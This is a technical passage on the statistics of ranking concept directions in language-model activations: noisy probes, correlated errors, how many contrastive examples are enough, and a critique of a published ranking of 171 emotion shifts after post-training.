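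For large $K$, the maximum grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln K}$. Going from 171 concepts to 1,000 raises the expected top value by only a fifth, while doubling the standard error doubles it. So if some probes are much noisier than others, that difference can matter more than the length of the list.

### A few noisy probes among many precise ones

Now suppose the true shifts vary, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Of the 171 probes, 150 are precise, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 21 are noisy, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2. The concepts with noisy probes are no more likely to have shifted than the others.

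The variance of an estimate is the variance of the true shifts plus the variance of the error. For a precise probe this is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its estimates have a standard deviation of 1.12. For a noisy probe it is 1 + 4 = 5, which gives 2.24. To find out who makes the top ten, we need the cut-off $t$ that ten estimates are expected to exceed:

$$150\,\bigl[1-\Phi(t/1.12)\bigr]+21\,\bigl[1-\Phi(t/2.24)\bigr]=10 .$$

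The solution is $t\approx1.96$ (its match with the familiar 5% threshold is a coincidence). For a precise probe, this cut-off is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so 4.0% of estimates (6 of the 150) exceed it. For a noisy probe, it is only 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, so 19% (4 of the 21) exceed it. The noisy probes therefore make up 12% of the list but 40% of the top ten and, by symmetry, 40% of the bottom ten.

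Noise affects first place even more, with one of the 21 noisy probes holding it in about 85% of such studies. On average, four or five of the six precise probes in the top ten belong there on their true shifts, compared with fewer than one of the four noisy probes. The noisy probes also look more impressive, but they are an especially bad case of the winner's curse, with an average estimate of 3.2 and an average true shift of 0.6.

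The effect is well known in rankings of things measured with unequal precision. *The impact of heteroskedasticity on uplift modeling* (2023) argues that when individuals are ranked by a treatment's predicted effect on them, high model variance pushes people to the top or bottom, and those with low variance tend to end up in the middle.

An obvious response is to rank by p-value, which penalises large errors. Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, show that this overcorrects. Ordering by raw estimate fills the top with high-error units, while ordering by p-value, or by estimates shrunk towards the group mean, fills it with low-error ones. They propose a ranking that maximises the expected overlap between the reported top list and the true one. For a list of ten, it amounts to calculating, for each concept, the probability that its true shift is large enough for the true top ten,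 and listing the ten concepts with the highest probabilities. Applied to the 171 probes, the rules give these results:

| Concepts ordered by | Noisy probes expected in the top ten |
|---|---|
| True shift | 1.2 |
| Estimated shift | 4.0 |
| P-value, using the full error | 0.03 |
| Probability of belonging in the top ten | 0.1 |

With the last rule, a concept can make the list ahead of another whose estimate is larger, as *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) also notes for its own selection rule. Even this rule lists almost none of the noisy concepts, although one or two of them truly belong in the top ten. Identifying those requires measuring the noisy concepts more precisely. If all of their error comes from the direction, reducing it from 2 to 0.5 takes 16 times as many pairs.

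Ranking by p-value penalises noisy probes only if the p-value accounts for error in the probe's direction. If the changes on individual prompts scatter equally in every direction, the usual standard error is the same for every unit-length probe, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking.

The top of a ranking can be correct even when the estimates are noisy. *Modeling the variability of rankings* (2010) starts from the observation that the leading few institutions in a ranking often keep their places while the rest change places. Whether the extremes are ranked correctly depends partly on the tails of the distribution of true values, which determine how far apart the leaders are. If all 171 probes had an error of 0.1, the difference between two estimates would have an error of 0.14. That is less than the expected gap of 0.34 between the two largest true shifts, so their order would usually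 be right, but it is about ten times the gap between neighbours in the middle of the ranking. With an error of 0.5, the order of the top two would be doubtful.

### Vector length and other choices of scale

How much noise a weak probe adds to a ranking depends on the scale used to measure shifts. Raw dot products are the riskiest choice. With 100 pairs, noise makes the strong concept's vector ($R=30$) about 1.14 times as long as $\delta$, and the weak concept's ($R=500$) about 2.4 times as long. The extra length comes from noise in random directions, so it increases the error in the dot product but not its expected value. If $\delta$ has the same length for both concepts, the weak one's direction error is 4.1 times as large, so the ratio of 4 between the noisy and precise probes in the example above is plausible.

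Raw dot products also produce larger shifts for concepts whose true vectors are longer. If the texts for rage differ from their neutral partners more than the texts for calm do, rage gets a larger shift than calm even when both vectors are equally aligned with $\Delta$.

Scaling each vector to length one removes both effects of length, but a direction accuracy $c$ below 1 still dilutes the true shift and adds a stray reading of $\Delta$. If true shifts have standard deviation $\tau$, and $\Delta$ gives readings of standard deviation $\nu$ along error directions, the variance of the estimates is

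$$c^2\tau^2+(1-c^2)\,\nu^2 .$$

Whether weak probes end up at the extremes or in the middle therefore depends on whether $\nu$ or $\tau$ is larger. The table assumes 150 strong concepts and 21 weak ones, each with 100 pairs, which makes $c^2$ 0.77 for the strong concepts and 0.17 for the weak ones.

| Stray readings compared with true shifts | Weak probes expected in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.3 |
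| Equally large | 1.2 |
| Twice as large | 2.6 |

If stray readings are small, unit-length scaling puts weak concepts in the middle of the list, even those that truly shifted. In the second row, weak probes take places in the top ten exactly in proportion to their number, but a weak probe's presence there is still weak evidence about its concept, since five-sixths of the variance of its estimates is error. Unit-length scaling does keep the stray part of a reading from exceeding the length of $\Delta$, however few pairs there are, while the error in a raw dot product has no such limit.

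Stray readings become large when training changes activations in some general way, for example by making every text look more like part of a conversation with an assistant. Suppose that 10% of the noise variance in the weak concept's pairs lies along one direction, perhaps because some of the texts are more formal than others, and that $\Delta$ has a component half its length along the same direction. With 100 pairs and both true vectors of length 1, the direction error of the raw dot product rises from 0.035 to 0.35, while the largest possible true shift is 1. A chance imbalance in formal texts between the two sides of the pairs can then move a probe to the top or bottom of the list, depending on which side has more.

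Removing that direction from $\Delta$ before reading the probes brings the error back down to 0.03, but it also removes part of the true shift of any concept that really involves formality. Large shared components do occur in practice, since 24 differently fine-tuned models had a common component that made up about half the length of each one's activation change.

Some researchers instead divide each shift by the standard deviation of that probe's readings across texts. The length of the vector cancels, so raw and unit-length vectors give the same result. This helps with the formality problem, because a probe that has absorbed much of a high-variance direction also has widely scattered readings, so its shift is divided by a larger number. But a probe can also have a small standard deviation because little varies along its direction. If two probes both shift by 0.5 and their standard deviations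 are 0.25 and 2, they score 2 and 0.25. This may be the right way to compare how unusual the changes are, but it doesn't measure whether either direction is accurate.

### Probes that rise and fall together

The calculation for 171 null concepts assumed independent errors. The errors of real probes are correlated, because the probes are all applied to the same $\hat\Delta$ and often share texts. Diedrichsen and colleagues also derive a formula for the covariance between two inner products, which separates the effects of these two causes.

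When two concepts have independent pairs, their probes share noise only through the overlap of their true directions. Noise from the evaluation prompts then affects both probes in proportion to the cosine between those directions. If the cosine between guilt and envy is 0.8, prompt noise that raises guilt by 2.5 standard errors raises envy by 2 on average (counting only prompt noise along the true directions). A reader who sees guilt, envy, shame and remorse in a top ten may take them as four separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, when the same prompt noise may have raised all four.

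Many pipelines contrast every concept with the same neutral texts, which makes the errors in the concepts' directions correlated. If each concept has as many texts as the neutral set, and the texts vary equally within each set, the error in the neutral mean contributes half the variance of each direction's error, so the errors of any two directions have a correlation of 0.5.

If this correlation of 0.5 applies to the whole error of 171 null shifts, the expected maximum falls from 2.7 standard errors to 1.9. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks, notes that independence is asymptotically the worst case for the maximum. It also gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ standard errors that holds for any correlation. For 171 concepts, this bound is 3.2 standard errors.

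Yet correlation makes the number of apparent findings much less predictable. With independent errors, about 4 of the 171 null concepts exceed +1.96 in a typical study. With a correlation of 0.5, the average is still 4. But in about one study in 44, the shared error is at least two of its standard deviations above zero, and 38 or more concepts exceed the threshold. Such a study would seem to show a broad change in the model's emotions, and the number of significant concepts would make the result look reliable.

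With raw dot products, an error from shared neutral texts does not change the order of the list. The neutral mean subtracts the same quantity from every concept's shift, so the error cancels in the differences between concepts. The error does distort the zero point, and therefore any claim about how many concepts went up. Scaling to unit length prevents the cancellation, because it divides the common quantity by a different length for each concept.

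### When only the tail carries the concept

So far a probe's reading has been an average over tokens or prompts. In *SuperActivators*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked at single tokens and found that most tokens belonging to a concept are hard to tell from background. They took images and texts in which people had marked where a concept appears, and computed the dot product of each token's activation with the concept's vector. They then compared the dot products for tokens inside the marked regions with those for tokens from samples without the concept.

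For photographs labelled by surface and material, and linear classifiers trained as probes on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, the background readings were roughly normal and centred on zero. The share of the concept's own tokens above the 98th percentile of the background grew with depth and levelled off in the middle layers, but many of the concept's tokens still had readings no higher than ordinary background. In deeper layers, a small group of tokens separated at the top of the concept's distribution, rather than the whole distribution moving up. Most samples that contained the concept had at least one of these tokens, which the researchers call SuperActivators. According to the study's page on the DebugML website, fewer than one in five of the concept's tokens belong to this group in most samples.

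They next tested which summary of a sample best detects the concept. Averaging the readings over tokens did much worse than using the highest token reading with a threshold set in the tail. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found.

| Dataset | Mean over tokens | Tail of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
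| COCO (photographs) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Sarcasm (text) | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| iSarcasm (text) | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.19 | 0.46 |

Part of this gain could come simply from taking a maximum. To check, Goldberg and colleagues kept the maximum and varied the threshold. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's own tokens passed, and it got worse as more passed. But the threshold hardly affected detection scores for sparse autoencoder features, which are directions learned by an auxiliary network trained to activate each one only rarely.

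A ranking by means can still work despite this overlap. Detection has to succeed on each sample separately, while a mean shift pools many tokens and prompts, and with enough of them even a small difference between the means of two overlapping distributions becomes measurable. However, different changes can produce the same mean shift. If 5 of a text's 100 tokens carry guilt and training raises their readings by 2 units, the mean rises by 0.1. It also rises by 0.1 if all 100 tokens drift up by 0.1 because of a general change unrelated to guilt. These two cases look identical in a list of means, and stray readings of $\Delta$ produce shifts of the second kind.

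Averaging over tokens can also weaken the probe itself. If the tokens that carry a concept make up half as much of its texts, the mean difference $\delta$ is half as long. With the same scatter, $R$ is then four times as large, and reaching a given accuracy takes four times as many pairs. Concepts that show in only a few words, as sarcasm often does, are therefore more likely to get weak probes than concepts that appear throughout a text.

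Researchers could report the shift in a high percentile of token readings next to the shift in the mean. The maximum is harder to compare because it grows by chance with the number of tokens. The largest of 100 independent background readings is expected to be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 500 is expected to be 3.0 above. If each model generates its own answers and one model's answers are longer, every concept's maximum would tend to be higher for that model even if nothing else had changed. This problem does not arise when both models process the same prompts.

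## Experiments: how many examples were enough

How many contrastive pairs a concept needs depends on its noise ratio $R$, which cannot be derived from theory for a particular concept and model. Researchers usually estimate the number of pairs with a convergence curve. They compute a direction from a large reference set, compute it again from smaller samples, and plot the cosine between the two against the sample size. Estimates from such studies range from about 100 examples to 4,000, partly because concepts differ and partly because the studies define stability differently.

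### Behaviours, languages and dialects

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, covers 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from 2023. Each behaviour has a set of two-choice questions about how an assistant acts or what personality it has. Braun ran each question once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't, and took the difference between the two layer-13 activations at the answer token. The reference direction was the mean of 500 of these differences. For each sample size from 15 to 150, Braun drew 25 random samples from the same 500 pairs and measured the cosine similarity between each sample's direction and the reference. For most behaviours, the mean cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun judged 150 pairs enough for most behaviours, but used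 250 in the other experiments.

The curves tended to rise more slowly for behaviours that are hard to steer, meaning that adding the direction to the model's activations changes its answers little or inconsistently. Braun also measured how long single pair differences were compared with their mean. The ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and more than 4 for the least. Since the squared length of a single difference is about $1+R$ times that of the true mean, these ratios imply an $R$ of about 3 for the first group and more than 15 for the second. An accuracy of 0.95 would then take about 28 pairs for an easily steered behaviour and more than 140 for a hard one.

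Language directions needed even fewer examples. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, used them to try to steer multilingual models towards knowledge of particular cultures. Each direction is the mean activation on sentences in one language minus the mean on sentences in the others. They computed directions for 28 languages at every layer of six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using the first 100 sentences, then the first 200, and so on up to 1,000. Across languages and layers, the median cosine similarity with the 1,000-sentence direction was at least 0.99 at 100 sentences and at least 0.999 at 500.

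A median gives little information about the slowest cases, though. When Al Ghussin and colleagues averaged each language's cosines over layers, the lowest average at 100 sentences was about 0.96 in the two Aya models but 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B. The largest model was no less stable than the smaller ones.

Language is well suited to this kind of measurement. Every token of a French sentence is part of French text, so averaging over tokens doesn't dilute the signal. The corpus also contains the same sentences in every language, so differences in topic largely cancel. A concept such as envy lacks the first advantage, and it has the second only if the researcher matches the pairs by topic.

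The highest figure comes from a study of Arabic dialects. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) contrasted 12,000 sentences in the Cairo dialect with their equivalents in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. They recomputed the direction with different numbers of pairs, starting at 1,000, in two Arabic-centred models, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B. At the layers they examined most closely, the directions from 4,000, 6,000 and 12,000 pairs were almost identical, so they recommend about 4,000.

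Elozeiri and colleagues required closer agreement, so their result doesn't mean that a dialect needs 40 times as many examples as a language. Even the smallest sample gave the same broad direction, and more data mainly smoothed it. Their sample sizes start at 1,000, so we can't tell from the curve whether 200 pairs would have been adequate for most purposes. By their own standard, they had too little data for two of the dialects they went on to steer, Riyadh and Aleppo, because the corpus has only 2,000 pairs for each.

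### Why a sample agrees with a reference that contains it

In the other two studies, as in Braun's, the small samples are part of the reference. Al Ghussin and colleagues say they took the first part of the same 1,000 sentences to isolate the effect of adding sentences. Elozeiri and colleagues' reference uses all 12,000 pairs that their corpus has for Cairo, so their smaller samples must come from those pairs too.

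To calculate how much the shared noise raises the cosine, suppose that a reference of $N$ pairs contains a sample of $n$. Because the same $n$ pairs enter both means, the dot product of the two errors averages $R\lVert\delta\rVert^2/N$ instead of zero, where $\delta$ is the true mean difference. Adding this to $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ and dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives

$$\cos(v_n,v_N)\approx\sqrt{\frac{1+R/N}{1+R/n}}.$$

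The true accuracy of the small sample is $1/\sqrt{1+R/n}$, so the reported cosine is always too high. Writing $c$ for the reported cosine and $a$ for the true accuracy, the relation becomes

$$c^2\approx a^2+\frac{n}{N}\,(1-a^2).$$

If the sample makes up 30% of the reference, the overlap alone closes 30% of the gap between the squared cosine and 1. The table shows the effect for Braun's largest sample size, 150 pairs out of 500. Its third column gives the cosine Braun would have obtained by comparing the sample with the other 350 pairs.

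| Noise ratio | Cosine with all 500 pairs | Cosine with the other 350 | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| No difference between the texts | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row covers the case where the positive and negative texts do not differ systematically. Each direction would then be pure noise, but the cosine between the sample's direction and its reference would still be 0.55. It would rise smoothly as the sample grew and reach exactly 1 when the sample contained all 500 pairs. A curve that rises and flattens near the right-hand edge is therefore not evidence that a concept direction exists.

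A separate reference instead makes a direction look worse than it is, because the reference's own noise lowers the cosine. This underestimate is less of a problem than an overestimate, and a researcher can remove it by dividing the cosine by the reference's estimated accuracy.

Nobody has to rerun the published experiments to correct for overlap, since the relation can be solved for the true accuracy:

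$$a\approx\sqrt{\frac{c^2-n/N}{1-n/N}}.$$

| Study and sample | Reported cosine | Corrected accuracy | Implied noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun, 100 of 500 pairs | 0.90 | 0.87 | 31 |
| Braun, 150 of 500 pairs | 0.95 | 0.93 | 24 |
| Al Ghussin and colleagues, median at 100 of 1,000 sentences | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Al Ghussin and colleagues, slowest language in Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 41 |

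Braun's reported values are thresholds that most behaviours exceeded, so most of the noise ratios are lower than the ones shown. The value for the slowest language is an average over layers, so its conversion is rough.

The corrections are small because these directions are fairly strong. A behaviour that only just reached 0.95 at 150 pairs would need about 225 for a true accuracy of 0.95, which is within Braun's usual 250. With Elozeiri and colleagues' large samples, the correction would be small even for a weak concept. At $R=500$, the cosine at 4,000 of 12,000 pairs would be 0.96 and the true accuracy 0.94. Overlap inflates the cosine most when a concept is weak and the reference is only a few times larger than the sample. A large concept set with a few hundred examples per concept is likely to contain such cases.

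Overlap between samples also makes error bars too short. Braun's 25 samples of 150 pairs all come from the same 500 pairs, so many of the samples share pairs. For a quantity that is linear in the unscaled direction, such as a raw dot product with a fixed activation change, the spread across these samples would be about 16% smaller than across 25 samples that each used new pairs.

### Scatter between fresh samples

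A researcher can also measure how much directions from repeated samples differ from each other, which requires no reference. Wenkmann and Garreau used this method on several types of data to test their theorem, which predicts that the variance of a concept vector eventually falls as $1/N$ with $N$ reference examples. They drew each sample with replacement from a pool of 1,000 examples for images and up to 50,000 for text.

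If the $1/N$ rule held exactly, going from 10 to 300 reference examples would divide the variance by 30. The table gives the reduction calculated from the curves that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted to their measurements. The image concepts are textures such as stripes, the text concepts are groups of adjectives, and the census concept is "male".

| Data and model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
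|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 21 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 30 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Census records, small network | 7.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The difference of means improved most with extra examples in every row, although for the census data it improved much less than the rule predicts. The support vector machine improved little in any row. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, logistic regression again improved only about sevenfold. Tripling the number of reference examples may therefore not reduce the variance to a third if the directions come from classifier weights.

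On the census data, a stronger penalty on large classifier weights also made the directions more stable. Changing the random seed that initialises the fit had almost no effect, which suggests that the scatter came from the choice of examples rather than the optimiser.

These curves avoid the overlap problem, but they don't show how many examples are enough for a reliable ranking. A variance has to be compared with the squared length of the vector to give an accuracy. The main experiments also keep the concept examples fixed, so the curves show only how quickly one source of error shrinks.

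### Steering and classification tolerate rough directions

Many researchers choose a sample size by checking whether the direction works. The most common test is steering, which can work with very few examples. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present CAM-Steer, a method that makes a model answer harmful requests safely. It uses one direction for each of seven categories of harm, such as violence or privacy violations. When a prompt seems risky, the method mixes the relevant directions and rotates the prompt's final activation towards the mixture.

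The experiments on Qwen3-8B varied the number of examples used to build each direction, and each direction was built three times at each number. A second language model judged the answers to 200 test prompts per category.

| Examples per category | Mean share of safe answers |
|---|---|
| No steering | 86.4% |
| 10 | 94.8% |
| 25 | 94.7% |
| 50 | 94.5% |
| 100 | 94.1% |
| 200 | 94.1% |

Steering worked no better with 20 times as many examples, but this does not show that ten examples determine the directions. For a concept with $R=30$, accuracy would rise from 0.50 at 10 examples to 0.93 at 200. Steering could work equally well despite that change, because a direction that is half signal still pushes the activation the right way, and a stronger push can make up for the loss. The random remainder may also have little effect on whether an answer is safe.

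In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the mixture of directions chosen for each prompt with an equal mixture of all seven, keeping the angle of rotation the same. The share of safe answers on Qwen3-8B fell only from 93.8% to 91.9%, which shows that the direction can vary considerably with little effect on that share. The permitted rotations were also very large, up to 120° or 150° depending on the category. Rotations that large might make some answers safe just by disrupting the original request, even if the direction was inaccurate.

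An error that is tolerable in steering can still move a concept from the middle of the list to the top, because nothing comparable compensates for it in a ranking.

A stable direction does not guarantee good steering either. Al Ghussin and colleagues' language directions were among the most stable reported, yet adding them improved accuracy on cultural questions by at most 1.5 percentage points for any combination of language and region, and some settings made the answers worse.

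Classification accuracy is the other common test. A label-efficiency curve plots a classifier's accuracy on new texts against the number of labelled examples used to train it. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, drew such curves for probes that detect environmental, social and governance topics in company reports and news. They refitted each probe on subsets of 1,000 training sentences and tested it on 500 others. Each probe combines classifiers from almost every layer of the model, so the curve describes a set of directions and the weights that combine them.

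Such a curve shows how many sentences a researcher has to label, but it can flatten long before the direction becomes stable. The next table continues the example of the weak concept with $R=500$ and noise spread evenly over 4,000 coordinates, with the direction computed as a difference of means.

| Pairs | New pairs in the right order | Direction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 88% | 0.41 |
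| 500 | 98% | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 99% | 0.89 |

At 500 pairs the classifier seems to have enough examples, but its direction is still 45° away from the true one. The middle column doesn't show most of the direction's later improvement.

A curve can also flatten because the labels are ambiguous or because the classifier relies on a simpler cue. For governance, the best of Hazenoot and colleagues' main probes classified 86.3% of sentences correctly, while a baseline that used only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases reached 85.6%. Because the difference is so small, the probe's accuracy is little evidence that its direction represents governance rather than the vocabulary that usually accompanies it.

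### Sample sizes in large concept sets

The noise ratios measured so far range from about 2 for a typical language to 45–270 for the Yoruba messages that Said and colleagues studied. The ratios for Braun's behaviours and for the story concepts of Scherbakov and colleagues are mostly between 3 and 30. Reaching an accuracy of 0.95 takes about 19 examples when the ratio is 2 and about 2,500 when it is 270.

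Researchers who work with many concepts tend to use samples near the lower end, because each additional example must be written and processed for every concept. Some use 20 sentences on each side. Wu and colleagues used 72, and another design uses 243. Sofroniew and colleagues' ranking is unusual in using 1,200 stories per emotion. The table shows the accuracy these sample sizes would give if the examples were independent. The noise ratios are 2 for the typical language, 30 for the strong concept and 500 for the weak one.

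| Examples per side | Typical language | Strong concept | Weak concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 72 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 243 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 1,200 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The table is probably optimistic for sets without matched pairs, because the measured ratios for languages and behaviours come from matched texts.

The smallest design in use takes one prompt per concept and subtracts the mean activation over 100 baseline words. Averaging over 100 words makes the baseline stable but doesn't reduce the noise from the single concept prompt. If activations vary as much across concept prompts as across baseline words, the strong concept would have an accuracy of about 0.25. The real figure may be higher, because researchers usually insert each concept into the same short template, which removes a lot of variation. Researchers can't check this from the data,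 because a single prompt can't be split into halves. Rerunning the procedure gives exactly the same direction, but that doesn't show that a second prompt about the same concept would give a similar one.

Different concepts need different numbers of examples. With a fixed budget, it is therefore better to write a first batch for each concept, measure how well the two halves of the batch agree, and then write more examples for the concepts where agreement is low.

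### What more examples do not change

A convergence curve cannot show whether the examples are of the right kind. Al Ghussin and colleagues had no sentences for some of the regional varieties in their task, so they substituted the nearest language code available, using a Kabyle direction for Arabic in Algeria and a Malay direction for Chinese in Singapore. More Kabyle sentences would give a better Kabyle direction, but Kabyle is a Berber language, so the mismatch with Arabic would remain.

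Braun's comparison of prompt formats shows that the problem can arise even when every format is a reasonable way to elicit the behaviour. The seven formats are the possible combinations of one or more of three elements: an answer appended to the question, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples that do the same. Braun estimated a direction for each behaviour in each format from 250 pairs.

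The cosines between formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. They were 0.25 to 0.86 among formats with an appended answer, and only 0.32 to 0.44 among the three formats without one. The position at which Braun recorded the activation may partly explain this. When an answer is appended, the model has already processed "A" or "Yes" and is predicting what follows, whereas without one it is still predicting the answer.

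Sampling noise cannot explain why the formats without an answer disagreed, because the most stable directions in the thesis came from among them. With an instruction and no appended answer, directions from only 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with their reference for most behaviours. After correction for overlap, that implies an $R$ of about 1, so noise at 250 pairs would lower the cosine between the directions from two such formats by less than 1%. Even with 10,000 pairs, the directions would disagree about as much.

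The prompt format may even cause the fast convergence. Every positive question follows the same encouraging instruction, and every negative question follows the same discouraging one, so any difference between the two wordings is identical in every pair. Averaging over more pairs does not remove this difference, which makes the pairs agree with each other whether or not it relates to the behaviour. A researcher who chose the format with the best convergence curve might therefore be choosing the one with the largest constant artefact. If each behaviour had many different instructions, the wording differences would vary between pairs, and averaging would reduce them. This would probably give a better direction, although the convergence curve would look worse.

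The difference between the formats did not show up in steering either. Averaged over behaviours, all seven formats moved the model's answers in the intended direction by similar amounts, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one format tended to be easy with the others. Braun suggests that each format gives a different linear approximation to a behaviour that no single direction captures.

The format of the examples could matter more to a ranking than their number. Suppose two teams use different formats to rank the same 171 concepts by the same change in activations, and the two directions they find for each concept have a cosine of 0.4. If the change has no preferred orientation relative to the directions, the two sets of shifts will have a correlation of about 0.4. The teams' top tens would share about two concepts on average, compared with 0.6 if the lists were unrelated. Yet each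 team could repeat its study with new examples in its own format and get nearly the same list.

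## Published rankings of large concept sets

Sofroniew and colleagues published the shift for each of the 171 emotions they ranked, so readers can check how close the shifts are to one another. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the study on open models, though mostly without the ranking.

### How the emotion directions were built

The model under study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, also wrote the texts. For each emotion and each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, it wrote 12 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, or 1,200 per emotion and 205,200 in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue and thoughts.

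Sofroniew and colleagues averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They then averaged these over each emotion's stories and subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions. This contrasts each emotion with all the others instead of with neutral text. Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the effects of topic largely cancel out.

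Finally, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the principal components of its activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. They removed enough of these components to cover half of the variance from every emotion direction, because variation in neutral text cannot be about emotion. Their qualitative findings also held without this step.

Subtracting the mean over emotions makes the 171 directions add up to zero, so their dot products with any change in activations also add up to zero, and some emotions can rise only if others fall. Scaling the directions to unit length makes this only approximately true. In the published list, 88 emotions rose, 82 fell and one stayed the same to four decimal places. A roughly even split was likely whatever training did, and a general rise in emotional activity would mostly not show up in the list.

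### What rose and what fell

To compare the base model with the post-trained model, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts that an AI assistant might face. Some were neutral and others were emotionally challenging, such as a question about how the model feels about being retired. In each model, they measured the cosine between each emotion direction and the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. They used the same directions for both models.

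| Largest rises | Shift | Largest falls | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | +0.0403 | Spiteful | −0.0304 |
| Gloomy | +0.0307 | Playful | −0.0279 |
| Reflective | +0.0299 | Exuberant | −0.0277 |
| Vulnerable | +0.0288 | Enthusiastic | −0.0272 |
| Sullen | +0.0278 | Smug | −0.0258 |

The shifts are small in absolute terms. The cosine for brooding rose from −0.0136 to 0.0267, so the angle between the activation and the direction changed by about 2°. The researchers conclude that post-training moved the model towards emotions with lower valence (less positive) and lower arousal (less intense).

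The appendix gives the mean reading of all 171 emotions in both models, but no standard errors or confidence intervals. The paper describes the kinds of prompts used but doesn't give their number. Readers therefore have to judge how reliable the order is from the list itself and the one correlation the researchers report.

The scores around the cutoffs for the top and bottom ten are very close. Unhappy is tenth at +0.0239 and hurt is eleventh at +0.0238. Eager is in the bottom ten at −0.0231, while vindictive and jubilant are just outside it at −0.0230. Brooding is the only emotion with a clear lead, 0.0096 above gloomy.

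The extreme shifts are also not outliers. The 171 shifts have a standard deviation of 0.015, and the shift for brooding is 2.6 standard deviations above their mean, close to the 2.7 that is typical for the largest of 171 draws from a normal distribution. The shifts may still be real, since real shifts can be normally distributed too, but their distribution gives no reason to treat the top few emotions as a separate group that training affected differently.

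### What the correlation of 0.90 supports

Sofroniew and colleagues calculated the 171 shifts separately for the neutral and the challenging prompts. The two sets correlated at 0.90, although the shifts on the challenging prompts were somewhat larger. They interpret this as a consistent change that does not depend on the context.

The correlation is good evidence that the list does not depend much on the choice of prompts. It also allows a rough estimate of the missing standard errors. If the true shifts were the same for both kinds of prompt, apart from their overall size, noise from the prompts would make up about 10% of the variance in each set. If the two groups also had similar numbers of prompts, the Spearman–Brown correction would give the combined list a reliability of 0.95, so about 5% of its variance would be noise. That corresponds to a standard error of about 0.0035 per emotion,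 or 0.005 for the difference between two emotions if their errors are independent.

By this estimate, brooding leads gloomy by about two standard errors. The emotions from second to twentieth place lie within 0.010 of each other, which is also about two standard errors, so much of their order could be chance. The true standard error may be smaller, because real differences between the two kinds of prompt also lower the correlation. Emotions with similar directions share much of their prompt noise, so differences between them are more certain than differences between unrelated emotions.

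Both sets of shifts use the same directions, so the correlation between them cannot reveal errors in those directions. If the 171 emotion directions were replaced with random ones, each set of shifts would consist of random projections of one mean change in activations, and the correlation would be roughly the cosine between the two mean changes. If post-training changed the activation at the colon in much the same way whatever the user had asked, this cosine could easily be 0.90, and meaningless probes would give the same correlation as accurate ones.

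Other evidence suggests that sampling error in the directions is small for most of these emotions. Hollowell applied the same method to six Gemma 2 models and compared the vectors from two halves of the stories. The median cosine between them was 0.944 to 0.956, depending on the model. With 600 stories in each half, this implies a noise ratio of about 28 to 36 and an accuracy of about 0.99 for the full set. If Claude is similar, 1,200 stories are enough for a typical emotion. A few emotions could still have much weaker directions, which a median would not show.

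How Claude writes about an emotion could still be a confound. For example, brooding characters might get longer sentences and fewer exclamation marks than exuberant ones, and post-training might change the model's own style in the same way. Hollowell found that word frequencies alone were enough to match an emotion's stories on one set of topics to its stories on another, from among all 171 emotions, about 88% of the time. Removing the emotion names did not reduce the accuracy. The directions could therefore partly reflect vocabulary, although this result does not show that they do.

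Directions for the same emotion word can differ greatly depending on the examples used to build them. Sofroniew and colleagues built one set of directions from stories and another from dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion but displays another. Directions for the same word had very low cosines between the two sets. The researchers interpret the dialogue-based directions as representing an emotion that the context implies but the speaker does not express. On this reading, the two sets represent different concepts, but the rank of "anger" would still depend on which set was used.

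The researchers also report that ordinary emotional dialogues gave similar results to stories. Ranking the shifts again with directions from those dialogues would be a more demanding test than adding prompts, because the old and new rankings would no longer share the same errors in the directions.

### Groups of emotions are better supported than single ranks

*Gemotions*, a replication on the open model Gemma 4 31B, lists ten pairs of near-synonyms, such as afraid and scared, whose directions have cosines of 0.946 to 0.974. In Claude's list, the words in each pair are eight places apart on average, and their shifts differ by about 0.003. Serene, for example, is 15th and peaceful is 25th. A gap of eight or ten places is therefore weak evidence that training treated two emotions differently.

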